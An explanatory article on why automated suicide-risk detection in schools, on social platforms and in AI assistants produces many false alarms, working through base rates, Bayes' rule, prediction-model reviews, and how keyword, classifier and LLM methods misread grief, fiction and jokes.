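# False positives in automated suicide-risk detection at schools and on social platforms

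## What suicide-risk detection is and what counts as a false alarm

Suicide-risk detection software scans what people write, post or search for, and sends someone an alert when the text suggests that its author may be at risk of suicide. Schools run it on students' accounts, social platforms on posts and live video, and the companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on conversations. An alert is a false alarm, or false positive, if the person is not in the danger it is meant to detect. If a person is in that danger but nobody receives an alert, the case is missed, which is called a false negative.

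In an invented example, a sixteen-year-old writes a personal essay for English class at home on a Sunday evening, in a document on her school account. She begins, "My grandfather took his own life when I was nine," and a few lines later she writes, "For a long time I wanted to be wherever he was." The rest of the essay is about his workshop and the stool she has just finished building there.

The monitoring company's software captures the text because the school has given the company access to student accounts. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, scores how closely the text resembles the kind of writing the company wants to catch. The company or the school has set a threshold, the score above which a given response follows, and the two sentences about the grandfather put the essay's score above it. At some companies an employee then reads the passage and can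 dismiss the alert, a step known as human review. Other companies skip this step and send the alert straight to the school with the girl's name and the flagged words. A counselor or an assistant principal there, probably without knowing about the stool, has to choose between talking to her on Monday, phoning her parents tonight and asking the police for a welfare check, which is a visit to see whether she is safe.

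### Schools, social platforms and AI assistants

Most school products follow this sequence. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell such monitoring to US schools and recorded what each claimed on its website in the first half of 2024. Ten claimed to use AI to flag student activity, and only six mentioned a team of people who review the alerts. Twelve monitored students around the clock, in and out of school. These findings come from advertising, and practice under a given contract may differ. Unlike the other settings, a school knows exactly who the student is and has adults who can see her the next morning.

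On social platforms, the staff who review posts usually don't know the users. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes two ways a post reaches reviewers at Facebook and Instagram. Another user can report it, or machine learning can flag it based on phrases in the post and worried comments beneath it. Staff review the post either way, and software sorts their queue so that urgent cases come first. A reviewer can send the author information about support or, if harm looks imminent, ask local emergency services for a welfare check. Platforms have no school counselor who can check on the person first, so the response can go straight from an online message to a visit from emergency responders.

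When someone is writing to an AI assistant, the mildest response can appear inside the conversation. On Claude.ai, a classifier triggers a banner that points to helplines, as Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer scheme that reaches outside the chat, in which an adult user can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this contact, and trained reviewers look at the case. The contact may then get a short message with no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour and acknowledges that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing."

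### Counting the errors

In all three settings a detection can end in four ways.

| | Person in danger | Person not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| **No alert** | False negative (missed case) | True negative |

Sensitivity, calculated from the left-hand column alone, is the share of people in danger whom the system flags. Specificity, calculated from the right-hand column alone, is the share of people not in danger whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV), calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged people who are in danger. The PPV matters to a counselor who receives an alert because it is the likelihood that the alert is correct.

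PPV depends on specificity and also on the base rate, the share of monitored people who are in danger. When that share is tiny, even a very specific system can produce mostly false alarms. Engineers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall", and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the tradeoff between them: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

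The threshold determines the tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* (Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski, 2023) describes a model trained on Norwegian adolescents' questionnaire answers to identify those who reported having attempted suicide. The model gave each adolescent a score between 0 and 1. With the cutoff at about 0.06, it flagged 85 percent of those who had reported an attempt and correctly left 76 percent of the others unflagged. A cutoff of about 0.29 raised that second figure, the specificity, to 97.5 percent. Raising the cutoff leaves the model and its scores unchanged, but it produces fewer alerts and misses more of the adolescents who reported an attempt.

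Companies adjust detection thresholds on live products. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response. Lowering a threshold reduces such misses but adds false alarms.

### What the alert is supposed to find

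None of these measures can be calculated until someone defines "in danger". Four definitions are in use, often without anyone stating which. A system may aim to find text about suicide, a person with suicidal ideation (someone now thinking about suicide, with or without a plan or intent), a person who has a plan, or a person who will go on to make an attempt.

The girl's essay mentions a suicide, so the alert is correct if it is meant to detect text about suicide. If she is well, it is a false alarm under every other definition. Suppose instead that the counselor learns the girl's grief came back this winter and she has had thoughts of ending her life but has no plan, and that she never makes an attempt. With the same essay and the same score, the alert is then correct if it is meant to detect ideation, but still false if it is meant to detect a plan or predict an attempt.

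These targets differ widely in how common they are. *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the 2025 results of the agency's regular survey of high school students. In the year before the survey, 14 percent had seriously considered suicide, 12 percent had made a plan, 6 percent had attempted it, and 1 percent had been injured in an attempt and needed a doctor or nurse. Deaths are far rarer. *Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors*, by Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues, cites a rate of 9.0 per 100,000 at ages 14 to 18 in 2021, or about one in 11,000.

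People can also write about suicide without being suicidal. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) examined 707 posts that their writers had tagged with terms such as "suicidal" or "suicidal thoughts". Annotators judged that 138 of them, about a fifth, showed no suicidal ideation or behavior. By their judgment, a program that flagged all 707 posts would raise 138 false alarms, even though every post was about suicide. A tag chosen by the writer is also a much stronger signal than a phrase in a school essay.

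Most suicidal ideation does not lead to an attempt. Dobin and Brent (2026), in *Which youth with suicidal ideation*, reviewed 52 studies of young people and found that features of the ideation, above all a plan or intent, were among the best predictors of who would go on to act. The share who do so is uncertain. The French study *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population* cites a review of 18 longitudinal studies in which 2.6 to 37 percent of people with ideation later attempted suicide. Even at 37 percent, a detector that identified ideation perfectly would raise mostly false alarms, if a false alarm is one with no later attempt. It would also miss some people who go on to attempt suicide. In a US Army study that Dobin and Brent discuss, 67.5 percent of the soldiers who attempted suicide had denied any ideation at their last assessment.

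The choice of target matters because each one calls for a different response. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit crisis forum into four levels of severity, each tied to what a clinician would do: make resources available, begin safety planning and follow-up, arrange a prompt evaluation, or treat the case as an emergency. They then ran commercial moderation tools, which vendors build to catch content that breaks platform rules, on the same posts and scored the results with F1, a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity and reaches 1 when both are perfect. OpenAI's tool scored 0.86 when it had only to separate the two more severe levels from the two milder ones. Across all four levels it averaged 0.395, because it too often placed posts in the most severe level. A platform that automatically called emergency services based on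 such a score would send responders to people who needed a conversation. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the test does not measure how often the tool would flag ordinary writing, which matters for the essay example.

Few providers publish their target, meaning what the system is supposed to detect. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, a summary of the work by O'Daffer and colleagues, notes that the school companies generally did not clearly define "concerning activity". Anthropic is more explicit and has different targets for different purposes. Its banner classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible ideation, so a banner shown to a novelist writing such a scene is not a false alarm by the system's own definition. When a concern about a user reaches the company by another route, such as a third-party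 report, Anthropic says it assesses the "specificity and imminency" of the risk, which is a much narrower target. A broad target suits a response that barely affects the recipient, such as a banner, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police.

OpenAI's published prevalence figures measure what conversations contain and don't show how many users were in danger. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The first figure counts users and the second counts messages, and they use different criteria. OpenAI itself says these conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

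Whether a flag counts as a false alarm can also depend on when it is checked. Haghish and colleagues followed their Norwegian adolescents for two years, including the model's false positives, whom it had flagged although they reported no past attempt. These adolescents were between 3 and 7 times as likely to report a first attempt by the end of the two years as those the model had not flagged, and the ratio grew as the cutoff rose. Haghish and colleagues conclude that such errors are better seen as "true alarms" and that prevention programs should include these young people. That seems right for deciding whom to offer a program. But these are relative risks, and even at seven times the risk, most of the group may never make an attempt. The model also used long questionnaires about depression, loneliness, family and school, so its false positives had many problems in their lives. A scanner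 that flags an essay because of two sentences has no such information, so we can't assume that its false alarms are early warnings too.

### Why the truth is hard to establish

Suppose a counselor talks to a flagged student, the family finds a therapist, and a year passes without a suicide attempt. The alert and the help that followed may have prevented an attempt, or the student may never have been going to make one. The record looks the same in both cases. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that when people at high risk receive an effective treatment, fewer of them suffer the outcome, so a sound model appears to have exaggerated the risk. The ambiguity can also make a system look better than it is, since a school or vendor can count every alert with no attempt after it as a life saved. A tally of alerts and outcomes cannot show whether the alerts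 prevented attempts. That requires a comparison with similar people who got no response, ideally from a randomized trial. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* also allows for ordinary records, provided that analysts adjust them properly for differences between the groups.

The bottom row of the table is harder still to fill in. A school that looks into every alert can roughly estimate its PPV. It can also approximate specificity, because nearly all the students it did not flag are in no danger. But it cannot estimate sensitivity without finding the students in danger whom the software missed, and schools seldom look for them. Hospitals have the same problem, even though they keep far better records. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* counted only the attempts treated at the evaluators' own medical center and did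 not ascertain deaths from suicide. If a flagged patient made an attempt and went to another hospital, the data would show a false alarm.

Researchers usually lack data on outcomes, so they mostly test detectors against someone's reading of the text. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a systematic review, counted 51 uses of keywords to decide who had a condition and 29 uses of phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with". Only 12 relied on a standardized questionnaire or the person's own account of when they were ill, and 4 on a known death by suicide. Expert readers improve on keywords, but they still judge only the text. In the Reddit study, two outside psychiatrists and the original one independently rated a sample of 20 posts and never differed by more than one level. That is good evidence that clinicians can apply the scale consistently, but it cannot show that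 the people who wrote those posts were in the danger the clinicians inferred. For the other 496 posts, the label is one psychiatrist's opinion.

Clinical records have the same difficulty. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset built from hospital notes and found that its labels reflect what clinicians chose to document. Notes with identical labels differed in timing, negation and how certain the clinician was.

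The remaining way to check an alert is to ask the person. Dobin and Brent cite a meta-analysis in which slightly under half of suicidal people disclosed their thoughts. When the counselor asks the girl on Monday, hears that she is fine and closes the alert as a false alarm, the entry is correct. But a suicidal student could give the same answer, and the school would then record a true positive as a false alarm.

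## Why rare events produce many false alarms

Most of the alerts a school receives could be false simply because few students are in danger at any one time.

If 50 of a district's 10,000 students are in the kind of danger its software is meant to detect, the base rate is 0.5 percent. Software with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Even with a specificity of 99 percent, it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,950 students, or about 100. Counselors then get about 140 alerts, of which 40 are correct. If the specificity is 95 percent, they get the same 40 correct alerts and about 498 false alarms.

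| Specificity | Students in danger flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 40 | about 10 | 80% |
| 99% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 95% | 40 | about 498 | 7% |

Better sensitivity would barely help. If the software found all 50 at-risk students and its specificity stayed at 95 percent, the PPV would rise only from 7 to 9 percent, because the false alarms come from the 9,950 students who are in no danger.

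The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. At 99 percent specificity, the software classifies 98.9 percent of the students correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would do better, at 99.5 percent.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition once a test result is known:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

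The numerator is the share of all students who are in danger and flagged, here 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. The second term of the denominator is the share who are flagged but not in danger, 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.00995. Dividing 0.004 by the sum of these shares gives 0.29, the share of flagged students who are in danger.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given student is in danger, called the prior odds, are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a flag is for a student in danger than for one who is not, and it equals the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). At 99 percent specificity it is 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 80 to 199 after the alert, the same 29 percent probability as before. At 95 percent specificity the likelihood ratio is only 16, which gives odds of 16 to 199,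 or a probability of 7 percent.

For a district's alert to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio has to be 199. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, that requires a specificity of 99.6 percent.

A second check multiplies the odds again. Suppose human reviewers pass on 90 percent of the correct alerts and 10 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds become 720 to 199 and the PPV rises to 78 percent, but four more students are missed. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. A reviewer who sees the same two sentences out of context may well make the same mistake.

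The base rate depends on what counts as danger. If the target is serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, which 14 percent of high school students have had, a system with a likelihood ratio of 80 has a PPV of 93 percent. If the target is death by suicide within a year, at the CDC rate of 9.0 per 100,000, the same system has a PPV of 0.7 percent, or one correct alert in about 140. Sensitivity and specificity would also change with the target, but the change would have to be very large to close that gap.

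### Scanning messages instead of people

So far each student has had one score, but monitoring software usually scores individual texts, and each student writes many. Suppose each of the 10,000 students produces 1,000 documents, emails, chats and searches in a school year, for a total of 10 million items, and each of the 50 students in danger writes two items that reveal it. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.99 percent per item, the software catches 80 of those 100 items and wrongly flags about 1,000 others. The PPV is 7 percent, the same as in the last row of the table, even though the false positive rate per item is 500 times lower than the rate per student there.

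If these errors occur at random, about one in ten students who are in no danger will be wrongly flagged at least once in a year of 1,000 items, and about one in three over four years of high school. Real errors probably cluster, because a student who keeps writing about a dark subject will keep setting off the software, so fewer students would receive more alerts each. Either way, a student's chance of a false alarm grows with the amount she writes.

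Actual volumes are much larger. According to its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), Gaggle, which monitors student accounts for US school districts, analyzed nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year. People reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, and the company notified districts of 482,203 incidents, which include guns and drugs as well as suicide. That is about one incident for every 14,000 items. If each incident came from one item and all of them were false alarms, the whole process would still have a specificity of 99.993 percent. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a near-perfect specificity per item without showing whether its alerts are reliable. A district can learn that only from a count of how the alerts turned out.

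Rarity also makes the base rate hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with a specificity of 99.9 percent would flag 0.1 percent of users, two thirds as many, even if none of them had written about suicide. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

### What prediction studies have found since 1983

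Psychiatrists faced this problem decades before schools bought monitoring software. In 1954, Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* described the limits on predicting infrequent events. Later critics of suicide prediction start from the result in Alex Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). Pokorny studied 4,800 patients admitted consecutively to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital, using most of the measures that earlier research had linked to suicide.

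*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a study in which Pokorny classed 803 of 4,800 patients as high-risk. Over the next five years 30 of them died by suicide, so 96.3 percent of the high-risk predictions were false positives. Another 37 suicides occurred among the 3,997 lower-risk patients. Pokorny wrote that a test that missed half of the suicides might be tolerable if it raised no false alarms. The number of false positives made prediction unworkable, and he named the low base rate as one cause, along with the poor sensitivity and specificity of the available tests.

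These figures give a base rate of 1.4 percent and a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is weak. A later US Army study that Nielssen and colleagues discuss applied machine learning to very detailed personnel data to predict suicide in the 12 months after soldiers left a psychiatric hospital. The 5 percent of soldiers ranked at highest risk accounted for 36 suicides, slightly more than half of the total, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Yet only 1.3 percent of that high-risk group died by suicide, a lower PPV than Pokorny's 3.7 percent. The Army study covered one year instead of five, and its base rate was about a tenth of his, which more than offset a likelihood ratio nearly four times as high.

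The broadest recent test is by Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They searched eight databases up to April 2025 and found 53 studies with enough data to count true and false positives and negatives, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They included only deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded studies that relied on self-reports. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent depending on the outcome and study design, specificity from 91 to 95 percent, and likelihood ratios from 6.5 to 9.9.

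The 82 percent figure comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select a group of people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who did not. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which record who self-harms in a population not selected by outcome, pooled sensitivity was 45 to 46 percent, so the models missed more than half of the cases.

Spittal and colleagues applied a range of likelihood ratios to populations with different one-year base rates. The ratios included 10, which is slightly above the best they observed, and 50, which is far above it.

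| Population and outcome | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

Comparing models by their published positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, can be very misleading. Two models studied in different populations had the same likelihood ratio, 6.2, but very different PPVs. In a Turkish case-control study of 218 people, 45 percent of whom had attempted suicide, the PPV was 83.5 percent. In a US study of mental health outpatients, where only 0.7 percent had the outcome, it was 4 percent. Someone looking only at the PPVs would think the first model was far better, when the difference comes from how common the outcome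 was in each sample.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of the research but more hopeful about the models. It covers 167 models, including both conventional statistical models and machine learning. Researchers had tested only 14 of these (8 percent) on other data, a step called external validation. All 167 development studies were at high risk of bias, as were 27 of the 29 external validations. Developers had checked only 15 models for calibration, meaning whether about 2 percent of the people given a 2 percent risk have the outcome.

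Algorithms can be hard to train on data in which almost nobody has the outcome, so developers of 41 models artificially evened out the numbers of people with and without it before training. A model trained this way overstates everyone's risk, because suicidal behavior is far more common in its training data than in reality. Developers later readjusted only one of the 41 models to the true base rate.

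Still, Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that held up in external validation, and they call blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based". They base this partly on the C index, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. The median C index in external validation was 0.81, comparable to that of heart disease models. But the C index does not depend on the base rate, so a model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. The two reviews' numbers are closer than their conclusions suggest. The reviews differ mainly on whether a model with a low PPV can be useful, which depends on what happens to the people it flags.

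### From health records to a current message

The models in both reviews draw mainly on health records, insurance claims and official registries, while school software reads what students have just typed. Bayes' rule applies to both, but false alarms are a harder problem for schools because most students are not psychiatric patients, so suicide risk is lower among them.

The base rate also falls as the time span gets shorter. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5 percent of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1 percent do so in the first four weeks. The base rate is much lower than either figure for an alert meant to find people in danger tonight.

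The sensitivities and specificities measured for hospital models do not apply to text scanners. A health record can show that someone belongs to a high-risk group, but it changes slowly and seldom shows what the person intends to do that evening. A message in which a student says goodbye to friends and names a day might well have a likelihood ratio far above 10. But a text scanner can find only people who write about their danger in an account it monitors, whereas a hospital model can score every patient with a record.

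*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of the link between recorded suicidal ideation and later suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 22 percent and a specificity of 96 percent for later suicide, a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. In the cohort studies from these non-psychiatric settings, 0.3 percent of the people who had expressed ideation died by suicide. Even a system that detected ideation perfectly would have these limits if it were used to predict deaths.

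That comparison is a somewhat unfair test of a scanner. Most of the 71 studies used clinically identified ideation, and the cohort studies followed people for nine years on average, so the results reveal little about the hours after a message. The content of the thoughts also mattered. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans, the odds of suicide were 8.5 times as high among people who had plans as among those who did not. In studies that did not specify the degree of intent, the figure was 3.2. A detector that can distinguish a plan from a passing thought should therefore do better than these averages, though four studies are limited evidence of how much better.

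Tests on actual messages have a different weakness, their artificial base rates. In the crisis-forum benchmark that Krishnan and colleagues built, 65 percent of the posts fell into the two most severe levels, and the researchers had deliberately collected extra posts from the scarcer levels. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 16 would have a PPV of 97 percent on that collection and 7 percent in the invented district. Krishnan and colleagues say their proportions should not be used to project how many alerts a live system would raise or how many would be right.

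### What "false" means in a false positive

In the Norwegian study by Haghish and colleagues, people counted as false positives later reported a first suicide attempt 3 to 7 times as often as unflagged peers. This is a good reason to use the term more carefully than in the calculations above, which all treat a false positive as a plain mistake.

The data came from a survey of 11,369 adolescents at 67 schools in 1992, repeated two years later. In 1992, 8.4 percent of those who answered the question reported a past attempt. Haghish and colleagues trained their model on 70 percent of the 1992 answers and tested it on the rest. At the lower of the two cutoffs described earlier, the PPV calculated with Bayes' rule is about 25 percent, so about three in four flagged adolescents had reported no attempt.

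The increase was threefold with specificity set at 60 percent and sevenfold at 97.5 percent. As the cutoff rose, the false positives also became more like the true positives in depression, loneliness and suicidal ideation. This suggests that the model was detecting lasting problems that often precede a suicide attempt, and that many of the false positives were young people who had those problems but had not attempted suicide.

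One flaw in the survey could inflate the result. In both years, it asked whether respondents had *ever* tried to take their own life. An adolescent who hid an attempt in 1992 and admitted it in 1994 would count as a first-time attempter, even though the model had correctly identified the earlier attempt and the 1992 answer was false. Haghish and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on this single question, but their main concern is that it didn't capture how serious the attempts were.

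With or without that flaw, the Norwegian model was wrong that these adolescents had already attempted suicide, but for some of them a high score was an early sign of a later attempt. A counselor who finds that a flagged student has no plan to harm herself can correctly record a false alarm and still have good reason to see her again. It would still be a mistake to stop calling these cases false positives. If 2 percent of unflagged adolescents go on to a first attempt, a sevenfold risk means that 14 percent of false positives do, so police sent to 100 of them would visit 86 who never make an attempt.

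To show that its false alarms are early warnings, a vendor would have to follow its false positives and their unflagged classmates for the same length of time, as the Norwegian researchers did, and compare the rates of attempted suicide in the two groups. Pointing to flagged students who later attempted suicide is not enough, because the CDC's survey suggests that about six of any 100 high school students picked at random would report an attempt in the past year.

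## How software misreads grief, fiction and jokes

How many harmless texts a system flags depends largely on how it turns writing into a score. Some products match keywords, some use a classifier trained on labeled posts, and some give a large language model written instructions for judging risk. Three invented texts, none by anyone in danger, show how each method goes wrong:

- A diary entry: "Two years today since my brother took his own life. I can't sleep, and I miss him so much."
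- A line from a short story: "'I want to die,' said Mara, and she blew out the lantern."
- A message to a friend: "one more page of homework and i'm going to kms lol" ("kms" is short for "kill myself").

### Matching keywords

A keyword program flags any text that contains a word or phrase on its list. If the list includes "took his own life", "want to die" and "kms", the program flags all three texts. Deleting "kms" would let the homework joke through, but also every message in which a student uses it seriously. A list also misses danger expressed in ordinary words. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The world would be better off without me", in which no single word is alarming.

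Careful work can improve a keyword list. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) built a list for teenagers by adding slang and deliberate misspellings to lists made for crisis text lines and online therapy. They counted some ambiguous words only when they appeared together, and marked word boundaries so that short abbreviations would not match inside harmless words. Their list outperformed two of the older ones on text from teenagers' phones. But no list can distinguish Mara's line from a confession, because both contain the same matching words.

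### Training a classifier

A trained classifier uses weights instead of a keyword list. Developers collect posts labeled suicidal or not suicidal, and an algorithm adjusts a weight for each word or word pair until the summed weights match the labels as closely as possible. To score a new text, the program adds the weights of the words and word pairs in it and converts the total, s, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

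Suppose training has produced a starting value of −3 and weights of 0.5 for "I", 3.5 for "to die" and −0.2 for "said", with zero for the other words in Mara's line. The total is 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. Without "said", the word that shows a character is speaking, the score would be only slightly higher, at 0.73.

The homework joke's score depends on where the developers found their harmless posts. If they used a forum for teenagers, who often complain about school, "homework" and "lol" might each have a weight of −1.5. With weights of 3 for "kms" and 0.5 for "i", the joke would score 0.08. If the harmless posts came from a forum about geopolitics, "homework" and "lol" might have no weight, and the joke would score 0.62. The diary entry is likely to score high either way, because people in crisis and bereaved people both often write about sleeplessness.

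Newer classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT, use the surrounding words to interpret each word. If the training posts include some fiction, these classifiers can learn that "said Mara" changes the meaning of a sentence.

### Instructing a language model

Developers can use a large language model (LLM) to classify a text without any labeled posts. They write a prompt that states the criteria, often with a few examples, and asks for a classification. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026) gets a score by comparing the probabilities that the model's answer would begin with YES or with NO. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM by training it further on labeled examples.

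A good current LLM would probably judge all three invented texts correctly if given them in full. It is more likely to fail when the monitoring software passes on only the words around a keyword match, so that the model receives "I want to die" without the mention of Mara. It can also fail because of its instructions.

Song and colleagues tested GPT-5 with three prompts on Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and half from r/teenagers. One prompt was an instruction to be ultra-sensitive and choose "suicide" when in doubt. With it, the model missed almost none of the r/SuicideWatch posts, but the published scores imply that it flagged about 82 percent of the r/teenagers posts. With a prompt for conservative judgment, it flagged about 15 percent of the r/teenagers posts and missed 10 percent of the r/SuicideWatch posts. Even this prompt included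 "School is overwhelming me, I can't cope anymore" as an example of a suicidal statement, though plenty of students write something like that in exam week.

### The kinds of misreading

| Error | Invented example | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Mention taken for use | "The word 'suicide' comes from Latin." | Discussing a word or a topic |
| Character taken for author | "'I want to die,' said Mara." | Writing fiction |
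| Past taken for present | "In eighth grade I wanted to die. I'm glad I told my aunt." | Describing a recovery |
| Another person taken for the writer | "My friend says she wants to die. What do I tell her?" | Seeking help for someone else, or grieving |
| Hyperbole taken literally | "one more page of homework and i'm going to kms lol" | Complaining |
| Quotation or set reading taken as personal | "'To be, or not to be' is about whether to go on living." | Doing an assignment on *Hamlet* |
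| Slang or dialect taken literally | "that video killed me, i'm dead" | Laughing |
| Snippet taken for the whole | "I won't be here on Monday." | Announcing a trip, as the next line explains |

Researchers who label text by hand have to rule out similar cases. The coding instructions in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) define suicidal intent to exclude metaphors, past intent, statements about other people and pasted documents addressed to someone else. They give song lyrics as an example of text that does not count.

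Software that looks for hate speech and misinformation also confuses mention with use. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that such systems flag people who repeat a harmful statement to rebut it. A student's essay on suicide prevention poses the same problem for suicide-risk software.

Some of these errors are worse than others. An alert about the girl asking how to help her friend identifies the wrong person, but the friend may be in danger. Bloom and colleagues also found that teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior wrote supportive messages to suicidal people about three times as often as other teenagers in treatment or with a psychiatric diagnosis. Jokes about suicide were equally common in both groups, so on this evidence they are little help in identifying teenagers with such a history, though the sample of 140 was too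 small to rule out a modest difference.

People cannot always identify a joke either. The coding guide in *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) lists the tweet "My suicide note will be a math worksheet" as a case where it is unclear whether the writer is suicidal. Trained staff in the study by Bloom and colleagues marked about 5 percent of the suicide-related entries as unclear.

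### How labels build the errors in

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of posts its developers give it. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024) describes a dataset in which all 18,566 posts from r/SuicideWatch count as suicidal, and all posts from forums such as r/geopolitics and r/confidence count as non-suicidal. A model can do well on this data by recognizing the topic, but it would then flag the bereaved brother, who writes about the same topic.

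Forum labels also distort comparisons between methods. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) tested how well several systems sorted posts into nine categories, based mostly on the forum each post came from. GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from 2024, missed 32.5 percent of the 2,000 posts labeled as suicidal ideation, while a classifier based on word weights missed 2 percent. The classifier had trained on 42,622 posts from the same collection, so it could learn each forum's vocabulary, and the LLM had not. If the LLM put a despairing post from this set under "depression", that counted as a miss. Kallstenius and colleagues warn that high accuracy on this data shows that a model can separate "language communities", not that it can identify people with a disorder.

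In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) read the five of 50 r/SuicideWatch posts that their LLM had missed. Two writers explicitly denied suicidal intent, and one was a caregiver asking how to help someone else. The other two expressed distress indirectly, and only those look like possible failures of the model. Tuning the system to catch all five posts would train it to flag caregivers.

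Collecting posts by keyword causes a related problem. The 138 tagged posts without suicidal ideation in *Reading Between the Signs* are the examples a classifier needs. The dataset's other 1,300 negative examples are much easier, because the researchers excluded any post containing "dead", "kill" or "I can't anymore". As a result, nine out of ten harmless training posts contain none of these expressions, which teenagers use innocently all the time.

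The people who assign labels often have little information. Five computer scientists, four of them undergraduates, labeled the posts in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), using criteria that psychologists had validated. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media* (2024) describes a 2024 competition dataset in which each user's last post is taken to represent their current state. The two annotators for *Beyond text* agreed on 172 of 176 posts, but they excluded posts whose intent they could not infer, which school software also has to score.

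A label can mean something different from what a buyer of the software assumes. *RSD-15K* (2025), a dataset, labels a post "Attempt" if it mentions a past suicide attempt, whether or not the writer has suicidal thoughts now. If a school treated "Attempt" as the most urgent category, a graduate's essay about surviving an attempt five years ago would go to the top of the queue.

Labels based on text may therefore predict nothing about people. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on indirect signs of mental illness in social media posts did well on the same kind of data but poorly on clinically diagnosed patients. The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* rated 13 of 18 studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

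### Why test scores overstate performance in use

Published scores on Reddit data are high. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV, of about 93 to 99 percent. But in many such datasets about half the posts are positive, the same artificial base rate as in the crisis-forum benchmark.

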